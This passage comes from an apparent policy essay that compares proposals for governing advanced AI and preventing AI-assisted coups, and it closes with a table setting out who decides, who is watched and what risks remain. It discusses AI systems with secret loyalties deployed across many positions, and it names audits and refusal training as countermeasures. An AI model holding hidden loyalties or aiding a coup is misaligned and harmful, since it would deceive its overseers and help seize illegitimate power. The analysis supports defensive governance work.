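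Secret loyalties in AI systems would be harder to notice than a human conspiracy, because copies of one model can fill thousands of positions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and tell several independent bodies what their best systems can do. They also want governments to avoid depending on a single supplier. These measures would require openness about capabilities and training, even if the weights stayed secret. A national project could adopt them, but its secrecy would make outside checks much harder.

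Amodei's embedded evaluators could check private companies' AI systems for secret loyalties, but a law that exempted military systems would leave out some of the most dangerous ones. MIRI's halt would prevent anyone from getting superintelligence for as long as the halt held, though existing AI might already be enough to help a ruler. Widely available open-weight models would make it harder for any group to keep AI to itself, but would also give more people the means to attack. Requiring several independent bodies to approve the use of the most powerful systems, as with divided nuclear launch codes, would reduce the danger of a coup without giving those systems to everyone.

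### The proposals compared

The table gives each proposal's likely distribution of power. Where its supporters have not specified something, the entry describes what would probably happen.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who is watched | Who may refuse | What ends it | Main danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National race (Aschenbrenner) | The US president and security officials | Researchers and foreign rivals | Rival states, at the risk of falling behind | No set end | War, hasty development or a coup from inside |
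| Deterrence and restricted access (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Each great power for itself | Rival projects, chip buyers and some AI users | States able to retaliate | No set end | A false alarm, or a breakthrough nobody detects |
| International halt (MIRI) | A coalition led by the United States and China | Chip owners and AI researchers | Outsiders, who risk action against their projects | A judgement that development can proceed safely | A secret project, or a halt that outlasts its purpose |
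| Pacing by law (Amodei) | Congress and a regulator | Companies at or near the frontier | Foreign companies | Congress can repeal it; the waiting period ends separately for each model | Foreign rivals, captured auditors and exempt military systems |
| Capability limits (OpenAI) | Companies at first; "society" in the end | Companies that agree to take part | Any company, unless a law binds it | Each limit ends when safeguards are adequate | Gaming the measure, and no clear enforcer |
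| Voluntary accord (White House) | The companies | Their own models and staff | Any company | A company can stop complying | Weak audits and competitive pressure |
| Shared ownership (Bostrom) | Directors, shareholders and the host government | Companies, under ordinary regulation | Investors, though not people exposed to the risk | The host government can take over | A race between companies, and control by the rich |
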